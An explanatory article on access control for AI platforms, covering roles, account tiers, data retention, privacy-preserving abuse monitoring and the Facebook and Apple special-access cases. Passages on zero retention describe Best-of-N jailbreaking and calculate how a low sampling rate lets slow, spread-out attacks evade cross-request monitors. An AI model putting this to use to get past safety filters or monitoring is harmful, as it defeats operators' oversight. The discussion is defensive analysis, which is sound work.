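# Access governance on AI platforms: account tiers, privileged accounts and insider misuse

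## Accounts, roles and permissions on an AI platform

Access governance means deciding who may see, use or change what on a computer system, and making sure the system enforces those decisions. An AI platform is a service in which a company, called the operator, runs large AI models on its own computers and lets other people use them. Some users type into a chat product, and others write software that sends requests to a model through an API, an interface between programs.

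Several groups have some form of access to an AI platform. The operator's staff include support agents, researchers and the engineers who keep the servers running, and contractors and suppliers often do parts of the same work. Anyone among them who has legitimate access and may use it beyond their role is an insider. On the customer side, individual developers sign up alone and build on the API, while companies buy access for many employees at once and appoint administrators to manage them. Many end users have an account in a chat product, but someone who talks to a model inside another company's app may have no account with the operator.

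Access on such a platform can expose four kinds of thing:

- **Customer data**: prompts, uploaded files and the model's outputs. Some customers have zero data retention, under which the operator does not store prompts and outputs after processing.
- **Restricted model behaviour**: models that are not open to everyone, or settings in which a model declines fewer requests in a sensitive field such as cybersecurity.
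- **Source code and research**: the operator's software, training methods and unpublished results.
- **Model weights**: the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the platform.

Abusing a restricted model and copying its weights cause quite different damage, because an operator can close an abusive account but cannot retrieve copied weights.

### Identity and authority

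A system must establish who is making each request (authentication) and what they may do (authorisation). Saltzer and Schroeder explained both for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and their account needs little updating. They describe a guard at a door who demands a match between something he knows and something the visitor possesses. They call the entity to which the system grants rights a "principal" and treat it as the unit of accountability, which an investigator can trace if something goes wrong.

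"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" gives the example of an airline whose reservation agents can make a booking, or cancel one for a passenger whose name they can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for certain flights. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Both agents have logged in correctly, but they have different authority. An AI platform has a similar choice to make about its support staff, who may need to open one conversation that a customer has complained about but don't need to search all the others.

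Authentication does not stop a dishonest reservation agent from misusing a valid account. Saltzer and Schroeder write that the biggest complication of a shared system is that the "intruder" may be "an otherwise legitimate user".

"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" lists eight design principles, presented as warnings rather than absolute rules. Four matter most for accounts. *Least privilege* gives every user and program "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Fail-safe defaults* start from no access and add permissions, because a mistake then tends to lock out someone who will complain, whereas a mistake in a list of exclusions lets someone in and may go unnoticed. *Complete mediation* requires a check on every access, including a new check after someone's authority changes. *Separation of privilege* requires two keys, held by different people, to open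 one lock, as with a bank's safe-deposit box.

Suppose someone asks whether O'Hara could gain access to file X. According to the paper, the answer depends not only on O'Hara's present rights but also on whether O'Hara can change who has access to the file, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on upwards. An account that can read nothing today may therefore be among the most powerful on the system. This is why the term "privileged account" covers accounts that can change or unlock things ordinary accounts cannot, as well as those that can read more.

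### Roles, attributes and split duties

Listing rights person by person becomes unmanageable in a company of any size. The usual answer is role-based access control, which Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, set out formally. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, then assigns people to roles. Two relations carry the whole scheme: *UA*, the set of pairs (user, role), and *PA*, the set of pairs (permission, role). A user opens a session *s* and activates some of the roles he or she holds. The session's permissions are then the union over those roles:

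permissions(*s*) = ⋃ { *p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* }, for every role *r* active in *s*

Roles mostly make administration easier. Sandhu and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations in which a role's permissions changed more slowly than its membership, so most of the daily work is moving people in and out of existing roles. Sessions also let users leave a powerful role switched off until a task requires it. In the basic model, though, users decide when to switch it on, so this protects against mistakes but not deliberate misuse.

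A role such as "support agent" is coarse because it grants the same access at all hours and for every customer. Attribute-based access control adds conditions. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls*, the catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes rules that combine facts about the person (job function), the action (read, write, delete), the surroundings (time of day, location) and the thing requested (a document's classification). An operator could write a rule that lets a support agent read a conversation only if the agent is handling an open ticket from the customer about it. This adds complexity because someone has to keep the ticket data accurate now that it determines access.

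Neither scheme produces least privilege by itself. Sandhu and colleagues note that a security officer can configure roles so that they violate the principle. NIST warns that role-based control can increase privacy risk when a role gives its members access to more information than they need. NIST's catalogue also leaves many decisions to each organisation. FedRAMP's *Access Control*, part of the US government's requirements for cloud services, specifies a few of them. It requires people with access to any security function to use an ordinary account or role for their other work.

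Separation of duties is meant to stop one person from completing a harmful act alone. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a cheque that requires both an accounting clerk and an account manager. The system makes the two roles mutually exclusive, so nobody can hold both. NIST applies the idea to security staff and asks that those who administer access do not also administer the audit function, since they could otherwise grant themselves a right and erase the record of it. For the most sensitive commands, it describes dual authorisation, where two authorised people must approve, and suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder. It also tells organisations to weigh the risk of waiting for a second approver in an emergency.

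All of this depends on each user identifier corresponding to one person. Sandhu and colleagues point out that if the same person controls two accounts, mutually exclusive roles no longer separate duties.

### How rights flow down

AI platforms structure developer accounts in much the same way. The organisation is the customer's whole account, headed by an organisation owner. It contains projects, each with its own keys and limits. People and service accounts (identities for software) work inside projects, and API keys let their programs make requests. OpenAI calls the subdivision a project, while Anthropic's *Workspaces* uses "workspace" for nearly the same thing. In the chat products, however, a workspace is usually the company's entire account, and its top administrator is the workspace owner.

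Roles granted at the organisation level can also apply to every project or workspace within it. At OpenAI, an organisation-level role applies in every project. At Anthropic, an organisation administrator automatically becomes an administrator of every workspace and can't be removed from any of them while holding the organisation role. Ordinary users and developers have access only to workspaces they are added to. Inheritance ensures that somebody can shut down a project whose creator has left, and repeating each grant by hand across a hundred projects would invite mistakes. It is still a design choice. Sandhu and colleagues describe "private roles" that keep a team's unfinished work out of its own supervisor's reach, but Anthropic's automatic administrator access doesn't allow that kind of privacy within the hierarchy.

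At Anthropic, an organisation's spending and rate limits are the maximum for its workspaces. A workspace can have a lower limit, but a higher one would not take effect. Roles work the other way, because an organisation-level role sets the minimum that its holder can do in its workspaces.

OpenAI's rules for combining roles are worth working through, because they produce a common mistake. A person's rights in the dashboard are the union of all roles, from the organisation and the project, whether held directly or through a group:

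rights(person) = organisation roles ∪ project roles

Suppose an administrator gives a contractor a read-only role in one project, but the contractor also belongs to a group with an organisation-wide role that can write files. The contractor can still write files, because a user's permissions are the union of those granted by all their roles. To prevent this, the administrator has to remove the wider role, so OpenAI advises putting contractors in a group with no organisation-level roles. A request made with a key is allowed only if the key carries the permission and its user has a project role that grants it, so the permissions available are the intersection of the two sets.

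Role names can also mislead. OpenAI's preset organisation role "reader" lets users create files and fine-tuning jobs (further training of a model on the customer's own examples) as well as retrieve them. This matters because, according to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, people make fewer errors when a mechanism matches their mental picture of it.

The top accounts also combine powers that the 1996 model keeps apart. In that model, only administrative roles carry permissions to manage roles, and only regular roles carry permissions to use data. If nobody may hold both kinds of role, administrators can manage access to data but cannot use the data themselves. OpenAI's organisation owner can manage users and keys and also read and write files. Anthropic's organisation administrator has all the permissions of its user, developer and billing roles. Combining these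 powers is convenient and probably unavoidable in a two-person start-up, but in a large company it makes the owner's login the most useful one for an attacker to steal.

Keys are at the bottom of the hierarchy but cause disproportionate trouble because they can keep working after the people who made them leave. At Anthropic, a personal key stops working shortly after its user loses access to the workspace. Older workspace keys, which have no owner, continue to work, as does a service account's key when its creator leaves. Role changes can also take time. OpenAI tells administrators to allow up to 30 minutes for them to take effect, which departs slightly from the principle of complete mediation.

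### An access table

The following table shows the access that seven kinds of account have to the four assets on an invented platform. The rows for the individual developer and the business member follow OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for their developer interfaces. The other rows are illustrative, and real operators may set permissions differently.

| Account | Customer data | Restricted model behaviour | Source code and research | Model weights |
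|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual developer | Own prompts, files and outputs | None | None | None; can only send requests to the model |
| Business member | Own work, plus files and threads in shared projects | None | None | None |
| Workspace owner | Member list and settings; perhaps members' chats | Can switch approved models on or off for members | None | None |
| Vetted organisation | Own data | Fewer refusals in one field, for a declared purpose | None | None |
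| Support agent | Account details; a conversation attached to an open ticket | None | None | None |
| Researcher at the platform | Samples with names removed | Models before and after safety training | Own team's code and results | Can run experiments on them, not export them |
| Infrastructure administrator | Whatever the servers store, though few tasks require reading it | Can change which accounts have it | Code that runs the servers | Can reach the storage that holds them |

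The most restricted customer account in the table does not come close to having access to the model weights, while the infrastructure administrator has some access to all four assets. Administrators have this access because they maintain the machines, whether or not they are interested in anyone's conversations. Nearly every role in the table has some access to customer data, which makes it the hardest asset to restrict. Customers have some control over the operator's access to their data. Anthropic, for example, has a setting that determines whether its human review applies to a given workspace's data.

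A cell in a permissions table can record what an account should be able to do or what it can actually do. An operator that records only the intended permissions will not find where the two differ.

### Three ways for access to fail

Take the support agent, who should see only conversations attached to an open ticket.

Suppose the support tool lets every support agent search all conversations. The operator has granted this right too widely, which is a failure even if no agent ever uses it. The operator can find this failure in advance by comparing agents' permissions with their tasks. To correct it, NIST calls for a periodic review that removes rights that are no longer justified.

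An agent can misuse access even when the tool works as intended. For example, an agent might open a ticketed conversation, recognise the customer as a former partner and read on out of curiosity. Authentication and authorisation both succeed because the agent's identity and permission are valid, but the agent is using that permission outside its purpose. Conditions on the ticket or a second approver can reduce the opportunity for such misuse. They cannot reveal the agent's motive, so detection depends on records of what the agent did and on someone examining them.

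A thief who obtains a staff member's password can log in and use that person's access rights. Stronger authentication and quick withdrawal of credentials help here, but training staff in confidentiality does not affect the thief. NIST gives both misuse by authorised users and misuse by outsiders with compromised accounts as reasons to log privileged functions. Both may leave the same log entry under the staff member's name, so an investigator who sees only that entry cannot tell whether to discipline the staff member or reset the password.

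Least privilege is the only one of these controls that helps in all three cases, because narrower permissions leave both the curious agent and the thief with less to take.

A single incident can combine several access-control failures. For years Google told developers that API keys for services such as Maps were not secrets and could sit in a web page's public code. In February 2026, Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* reported that these keys could become credentials for Gemini, Google's AI model. When anyone enabled the Gemini API on a Google Cloud project, the project's existing unrestricted keys gained access to it, with no warning to their owners. New keys were unrestricted by default, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 live keys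 with this problem. One belonged to Google and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

That figure is for exposed keys, not thefts, and Truffle Security sells tools that look for leaked credentials. But Google's response supports the finding. Google first judged the behaviour intended, then reclassified it as a bug after Leon's team produced examples from Google's websites. The keys' overly broad permissions allowed anyone who copied one to access files the project had stored through Gemini and run up charges on its account. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays developers' accounts of losses, including a Reddit post about $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of the theft of a Gemini key.

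The Gemini API began rejecting unrestricted standard keys on 19 June 2026, and Google set September 2026 as the date when it would stop accepting all standard keys. Google's *Using Gemini API keys* explains that standard keys identify a project for billing but not the caller, which limits how finely their permissions can be set. Each replacement key acts as a particular service account and, by default, works only with the Gemini API. Someone who steals a replacement key can still act as that service account until Google or the owner blocks the key.

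## How customer accounts are divided into tiers

The damage a thief can do with a stolen key depends on the account it belongs to. AI companies sort accounts into tiers, each with its own rights, limits and data terms. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to individuals as Free, Go, Plus and Pro, and to organisations as Business, Enterprise and Edu, with further versions for teachers and for healthcare. Developers buy the API separately.

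The privacy of a prompt depends on whether the account has consumer terms, standard business terms, or business terms with zero data retention. Most of the tier names don't affect this. A ChatGPT Pro subscriber has consumer terms, as does someone on the free plan, while a developer who has just bought a few dollars of API credit has business terms.

### What moves an account up

OpenAI caps how many requests and tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) an organisation can send through its API per minute, and the caps depend mainly on how much the organisation has spent. There are three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, and an organisation moves up automatically when its total credit purchases reach a threshold. According to the software vendor Respan, a new organisation on the Build tier gets 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens a minute on OpenAI's flagship models, rising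 to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens after $500 of purchases.

Account age used to count as well. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists an earlier scheme with five paid tiers. The first cost $5, and the fifth required $1,000 and at least 30 days since the first successful payment. OpenAI's current description mentions only purchases. The wait probably improved security somewhat, since a month gives the owner of a stolen card time to notice the charges, but it also delayed honest start-ups whose product had suddenly become popular.

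Paying more and waiting longer do not prove who a customer is. In *Request for Tier 5 API Access for Load Testing and Production Deployment*, a 2025 thread on the same forum, a reply to a developer said that OpenAI typically granted higher tiers on verified billing history and demonstrated need. It also advised making sure the organisation was verified, meaning that OpenAI had checked its identity. Verification ties an account to an organisation, but it establishes little about the people who type the prompts. Willing (2026), in *Fable 5's Double Exposure*, wrote of a "near-total absence of identity infrastructure" around the most capable AI systems.

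A higher tier doesn't unlock every model. OpenAI treats rate limits and model access separately, and some models have their own requirements. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available, but only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model and fewer safeguards. Government accounts can also have different model access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* listed the US government among the few customers with access to the original Mythos 5.

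Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention and must accept additional requirements. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps prompts and responses out of its abuse logs but lets features that store data keep working. A customer that wants OpenAI to store its content outside the United States needs approval for one of these controls and must sign a contract amendment. OpenAI charges 10% more for requests sent to its region-specific addresses if they use an eligible model released on or after 5 March 2026.

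### What changes with the tier

The table draws on OpenAI's API documentation, OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, and the rules for Anthropic's strongest models. "Standard business terms" covers both the API and the chat products that companies buy for their staff.

| | Consumer, free or paid | Standard business terms | API with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Depend on the plan | On OpenAI's API, rise with credit purchases | Same; large customers can buy reserved capacity |
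| Models | Generally available ones | Generally available ones; restricted ones after approval | OpenAI can exclude particular models; Anthropic's strongest need a special arrangement |
| Fine-tuning | No | Through OpenAI's API | Possible, but outside the zero-retention promise |
| Training on the customer's data | At OpenAI, yes unless the user opts out | No, unless the customer opts in | No, unless the customer opts in |
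| Retention | In the account; at least 30 days for Anthropic's strongest models | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's API abuse logs; some features store data until the customer deletes it | None for eligible features, with exceptions |
| Reading by staff | Possible | Possible while the operator holds the text | No, apart from legal and safety exceptions |
| Administrative controls | Personal settings | Roles, projects and spending limits; customer-held keys for some | Also retention settings for each project |

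The label "zero data retention" is most likely to mislead customers who use fine-tuning. A customer with the setting on can still upload training examples and other files and submit batch jobs, and OpenAI may keep all of these until the customer deletes them. OpenAI documents this retention for each feature, but a compliance officer who has read only the contract's heading won't expect it.

### One prompt in two accounts

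Suppose a hospital employee asks a model to shorten a letter about a patient. She does it first at home, in a personal account.

If she uses Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic keeps the letter and the answer for at least 30 days, and automated safety systems assess them. Paying for a better individual plan doesn't change this. If she uses ChatGPT, OpenAI can also train on the conversation unless she has opted out. A contractor may read it too. According to a Tom's Guide headline, OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations. A later section examines this practice.

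At work she uses the hospital's own software, which sends the letter to OpenAI through the API. Under standard terms OpenAI doesn't train on the letter, but it may store two copies. One can go into the abuse monitoring log, along with the results of the automatic classifiers that checked it. OpenAI can keep these for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. The other copy is "application state", which lets the software resume the conversation later. For OpenAI's main interface this also lasts 30 days by default. If the hospital's programmers chose the separate feature for long-running conversations, it lasts until somebody deletes it.

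With zero data retention, the log contains no copy of the letter, and OpenAI ignores any instruction from the hospital's software to store the response. OpenAI may still keep encrypted intermediate results of the computation on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours, to avoid repeating work. Jobs that run in the background leave response data on disk for about ten minutes. If the software passes the letter on to another company's service, that company's terms apply. If an attached image looks like child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for a person to review, whatever the customer's settings.

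Automatic checks still run on each request individually under zero data retention. For GPT-5, OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a classifier that sorts requests by risk. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. A hospital can avoid this by giving each end user an identifier, so that OpenAI can block one person instead.

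If the employee had used the hospital's ChatGPT workspace instead, the letter would have stayed in her chat history. OpenAI says in its Slack app directory entry that it separates enterprise data by organisation and monitors data flows to help keep that data out of its logging systems. When a user deletes something, OpenAI permanently removes it within 30 days unless legal, security or compliance obligations prevent this. The hospital's administrators might be able to read the chat, which is a separate problem from access by OpenAI.

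### Why zero retention conflicts with abuse monitoring

An operator that deletes every prompt cannot compare new requests with earlier ones. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes a series of questions that each look like ordinary research but together suggest someone is preparing a cyberattack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives a more mechanical example, Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through.

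Rate limits do little to stop someone from trying variations of a request until one gets past a filter. Respan reports that OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows 5,000 requests a minute, so 500 variations take six seconds. If the filter checks each request separately, each variation is another chance to get through, and deleting the 499 that failed removes the best evidence that anyone was trying.

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and outputs from its strongest models, the Mythos class (which includes Fable), for 30 days, even when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Forrester noted that this overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep those agreements for older models, so in practice they had to choose between zero retention and the strongest models.

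Under restrictions that came with the policy, Anthropic's staff can't read an affected organisation's retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for instance after an automated system flags it, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. These restrictions may still not be enough for a bank or a law firm, because its duties of confidentiality can restrict who outside the firm sees a document.

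### Private Safety Processing

On 19 August 2026 OpenAI previewed a way to keep both zero retention and monitoring across requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains the general idea, and the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* fills in details from OpenAI's implementation guide. For the hospital it would work like this:

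1. The employee's prompt reaches OpenAI's servers, which run the model and the usual checks on that single request.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule happens to pick it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the hospital's own cloud storage. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital must not delete it sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to the record, but no copy. Its automated systems use the stored content to look for patterns across related exchanges.
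4. If they find one, OpenAI's staff learn the category of the alert and its severity. The hospital receives the full alert and can investigate, and if it wants to appeal it can choose to show OpenAI the text.

OpenAI began rolling this out on 22 September. It is also developing a version in which it stores the records, encrypted with keys the customer controls.

The hospital can check that the records arrive in its own storage, and if it has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt them. It can't check the first step. The model needs a readable prompt, so OpenAI's servers handle the letter before any encrypted record exists. The hospital has to trust OpenAI that no other copy survives, and trust its account of what the classifiers look for and how little information the alert contains.

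Customer-held keys for ordinary stored data have a similar limit. According to OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ*, OpenAI stores the data with an encrypted data key, asks the customer's key service to unlock that key, and then decrypts the data itself. The customer can prevent the next reading by refusing the request, but cannot undo an earlier one.

Better hardware could replace some of this trust with proof. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses remote attestation, in which a machine produces cryptographic evidence of the software it is running. The difficulties he lists include software updates, appeals and the question of where the trusted part of the system ends. Updates are a problem because proof about one version of the software doesn't cover the next.

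There is also a question about how much the system can catch. On Convective's account, an exchange enters the record only if a single-request classifier refers it or the sampling rule selects it. But the reason for building the system was that some attacks consist of requests that look harmless one by one. For those, detection depends on the sample. OpenAI's sampling rate may be high or low; take 1% for illustration, with each exchange sampled independently. An attack spread over ten harmless-looking requests then leaves two or more records, the least one could compare, with a probability of

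1 − 0.99¹⁰ − 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.4%

An attack of a thousand requests would leave about ten records on average, so at a low sampling rate the design would work much better against noisy attacks such as Best-of-N jailbreaking than against slow, careful ones.

Anthropic had a similar scheme by 1 September, when Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) appeared. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated monitoring of a rolling window of traffic, which customers can choose to keep in their own cloud storage. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. More than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, helped with the design. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications.

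Anthropic relaxed its rule for these customers in under three months, although it had argued that effective detection "requires storing data for a meaningful period of time". Perhaps it judged that a bank's own staff were a smaller risk than the general public. The banks' business must also have been a factor, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called OpenAI's announcement a "competitive wedge" against Anthropic.

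Both schemes give the customer more to do. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, as saying that under OpenAI's design the vendor holds the alert but the customer has to handle the case, and that zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it. A large bank has a team to investigate alerts, but a twenty-person company with the same setting may have nobody who knows what to do with one.

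### Do paying customers get more privacy and less scrutiny?

Paying for an account does not by itself give a customer much privacy. OpenAI has never offered zero data retention on its individual plans, including the paid ones. Companies that negotiate get more privacy, mainly because fewer people at the AI company can read their prompts. Automated systems still check those prompts, and under the new schemes the checks extend across requests.

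There are decent reasons for the difference, since a bank that signs a contract offers assurances that an anonymous free account doesn't. The bank has a name, an address and a lot to lose. OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. Such a customer often monitors its own staff already, and has people with permission to read documents that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic should see.

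The weak point in the argument is "known identity", because OpenAI may know the bank without knowing who is using the bank's API key. Anthropic reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved stolen enterprise credentials, and that these are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic. It gives no numbers, and it was defending its own retention policy at the time. Still, the claim is plausible. OpenAI sets rate limits for organisations and projects rather than users, so unless the company has set tighter limits on its projects, a thief can use up to perhaps 40 million tokens a minute. The thief's requests are also mixed in with those of thousands of employees, whereas the same traffic would stand out on a student's account.

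Both schemes send the details of an alert to the customer. A customer whose access was stolen will want them, but when the customer is the abuser, the details go to the suspect. OpenAI can still cut off the account based on the alert's category and severity, but it can't tell from those whether the customer is testing its own defences or breaking into someone else's systems. To read the text without the customer's help, OpenAI can use what it calls Safety Retention, which lets it keep and review flagged content from a specific customer to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify that customer in writing.

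## Special access for companies on Facebook and Apple

Large customers of AI companies can negotiate terms that ordinary accounts don't get. Facebook and Apple gave corporate developers special rights in the 2010s, and lawsuits, parliamentary inquiries and reporters have since made much of the detail public. Facebook closed the interface involved to ordinary apps in 2015, and Apple's clash with Facebook and Google took place in January 2019. These cases are still worth studying because the record covers both why the exceptions were granted and how difficult they were to withdraw.

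### How an app could read its users' friends

In April 2010 Facebook launched the first version of its Graph API, which let outside apps request data about Facebook's users. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) explains how it worked. Suppose Anna installed a quiz app. Facebook showed her a screen listing the data the app requested, and she agreed. Facebook then sent the app data about Anna and her friend Ben, who had never seen the screen. The app could request dozens of items about Ben, including his birthday, photos, work history and "likes".

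Anna's apps could get Ben's data even if he had restricted his posts to friends. To prevent this, he had to find a setting called "Apps others use" on a separate page, where someone who used no apps had little reason to look. By default Facebook shared every category except "Interested in" and religious and political views, and very few people changed this. Facebook (2018) argued to two German parliamentary committees that people had accepted the practice in its terms and saw reminders when they used apps themselves. But Facebook treated Anna's consent as permission to share Ben's data, when it could reasonably cover only her own.

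By August 2013 Facebook had decided to end the practice. The next month it audited a set of apps and found that one had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. An employee commented that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

### Cambridge Analytica

In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps would lose access to friends' data. The restriction applied to new apps immediately, but existing apps had a year to adjust. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, already had a research app on the platform. Writing for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Opinion of the Commission*, Phillips explained that this made Kogan "an appealing partner" for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that wanted to profile American voters. In June 2014 Kogan's new company signed a contract with the consultancy's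 British affiliate, and he converted the research app into a commercial one that kept its access to friends' data.

Recruiters paid people a few dollars to take a survey and share their Facebook data. Half the participants at first refused to share their data, so Kogan and his partners added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifying information, but it still collected their Facebook user IDs.

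Facebook rejected a second version of Kogan's app under its new review process, according to *Questions for the Record* (2018), the company's answers to a US senator. The first version could still collect friends' data until May 2015.

About 300,000 people worldwide installed the app. Schroepfer (2018), in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*, wrote as the company's chief technology officer that Cambridge Analytica may have received information about up to 87 million people. That gives

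87,000,000 ÷ 300,000 = 290 profiles per install

Phillips gives narrower figures of 250,000 to 270,000 users in the United States and 50 to 65 million friends, or roughly 185 to 260 friends per user.

The larger figure is a maximum. Facebook had not kept records of when each person installed the app, so it counted everyone who might have been an installer's friend at any time while the app could collect friends' data. Kogan may also have passed on only the American data. In Germany, Facebook counted 65 installs and 309,815 other people potentially affected. That is nearly 4,800 people per install, so most were presumably friends of people who had installed the app in other countries.

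It is doubtful how much the data helped anyone win votes, but Facebook had failed to control access to it either way. The mathematician David Sumpter tested the method on a similar data set, and his written evidence appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cambridge Analytica and Other Facebook Partners* (2025), the record of a 2018 hearing. His model could tell Democrats from Republicans about 85% of the time, but he could test it only on people who had stated a party, and a campaign has little need for a model to identify them.

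After press reports in December 2015, Facebook demanded that Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and its affiliates delete the data. Kogan and the British affiliate certified that they had done so, but Phillips found that others still held material from the app. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (2019), Facebook continued to describe such misuse to investors as hypothetical until March 2018.

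### The companies that kept their access

On 30 April 2015 Facebook withdrew the old interface from general use, but some companies kept special access. In June 2018 Facebook described this access in its answers to the Senate and in a 747-page document sent to the House of Representatives. The table combines the Senate answers with accounts of the House document in RCC's *Facebook Reveals Apps, Others That Got Special Access to User Data* and Engadget's *Facebook shared user data with 52 tech companies* (2018).

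| Who had access | Number | Facebook's reason | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| App developers, including the dating app Hinge and the courier UPS | 61 | Time to comply with the new rules | Less than six months after May 2015; January 2016 for one company |
| Companies with access left over from a test | 5 | Trying out features | Facebook had revoked it by June 2018 |
| Makers of devices and software, including Apple and Huawei | 52 | Making Facebook work on their products | 38 partnerships already over by June 2018; three to continue |

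The Department of Justice alleged in its complaint that more than two dozen "Whitelisted Developers" privately kept access to friends' data, some for months and others for years. Facebook gave a higher number, probably because it was counting something different. But "years" is hard to reconcile with Facebook's description of brief extensions, unless it refers to the leftover test access, some of which lasted until June 2018. Facebook settled the case, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

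More evidence came from Six4Three, an app developer that was suing Facebook over losing access to friends' data. In December 2018, a UK parliamentary committee published internal Facebook papers it had obtained from Six4Three. PBS's *UK accuses Facebook of giving certain companies preferential access to users data* quotes the committee's conclusion that companies such as Airbnb and Netflix "maintained full access to friends data", and that it was not clear how Facebook had chosen them. DIGIT reported that Lyft also received access, while Ticketmaster and Vine, owned by Facebook's competitor Twitter, did not. In 2014, Facebook had identified about 100 apps as "Mark's friends" or "Sheryl's friends", after its two most senior executives.

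According to the Justice Department, Facebook also considered tying access to advertising spending in 2013. It would have asked apps that spent more than $250,000 on its mobile advertising to confirm that they needed their data, and apps that spent less would have lost access.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) describes the extensions as short-term measures that kept people from losing functions while developers updated their apps. The company noted that Six4Three had sued to get friends' data for its own app, Pikinis, and accused it of having "cherrypicked" the documents. Facebook told the German committees that the device partnerships let other companies build things like BlackBerry's Facebook app. ETCentric's *Facebook Reveals More Data Sharing Details in New Report* quotes Facebook vice president Ime Archibong as saying that the company used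 special deals with developers "to test new features or when winding down products".

Much of this is reasonable. A popular app may take months to rewrite, and a phone can't show its owner's Facebook friends without fetching data about them. Six4Three had an interest in which papers people saw, but the Justice Department's allegations about whitelisting don't rest only on the papers Six4Three selected.

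The defence is weakest for the companies that still had access left over from testing. Facebook said that they "theoretically could have accessed limited friends' data" and that it knew of none that had. But they kept this access for about three years after the general cutoff, and Facebook discovered it only during a review of apps prompted by the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook's records were too poor to trace most of the data that developers had taken from the platform.

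### What the 2019 order required

The Justice Department alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 FTC order against misleading users about their privacy. To settle the case, Facebook agreed in July 2019 to a new order and a $5 billion penalty, about a month's revenue at its 2018 rate. FTC (2019) described the aim as changing Facebook's "entire privacy culture".

Before 2014, most developers only had to agree to Facebook's policies. An automated tool checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but nobody read the policy. Under the new order, developers must certify each year that they comply with Facebook's rules and state why they need each type of data. Facebook must deny access to those that don't. It must also monitor developers with manual reviews, automated scans and tests at least once a year.

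The order also lets Facebook consider only the seriousness of the violation, the developer's conduct and history, and the law when it punishes a developer, so it can't consider the developer's advertising budget. This seems to me the best part of the order, since the Justice Department had alleged that Facebook punished profitable developers more slowly and lightly. The yearly certificate is weaker, because Kogan had also been willing to sign one.

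Facebook continued to give some companies special access. In later preliminary findings, the FTC distinguished public interfaces, which are open to all developers, from partner interfaces, which Facebook grants to individual companies through a separate approval process.

### Apple's enterprise certificates

Apple normally reviews iPhone apps before they appear in the App Store. Its Developer Enterprise Program lets companies distribute internal apps, such as one for booking seats on the office shuttle, to their own staff without this review. Apple gives each company a certificate, a digital credential for signing its apps, and the company promises to use it only for internal apps. An iPhone will run a signed app once the phone's owner or the employer's management software has marked the company as trusted.

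Facebook and Google broke that promise. On 29 January 2019 the news site TechCrunch reported that Facebook had been paying people aged 13 to 35 up to $20 a month to install an app called Facebook Research. The app sent their phones' internet traffic through Facebook's servers and could expose data that encryption would normally protect. Facebook had withdrawn a related app, Onavo Protect, from the App Store in August 2018 after Apple objected to its data collection, so the new app probably would not have passed review. Google gave people gift cards for letting its app, Screenwise Meter, monitor how they used their devices.

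Facebook replied that participants had agreed to the data collection and that teenagers had needed a parent's consent. Their consent may answer a complaint about secrecy, but it did not release Facebook from its agreement with Apple. Google apologised and said that its app should not have been in the enterprise programme.

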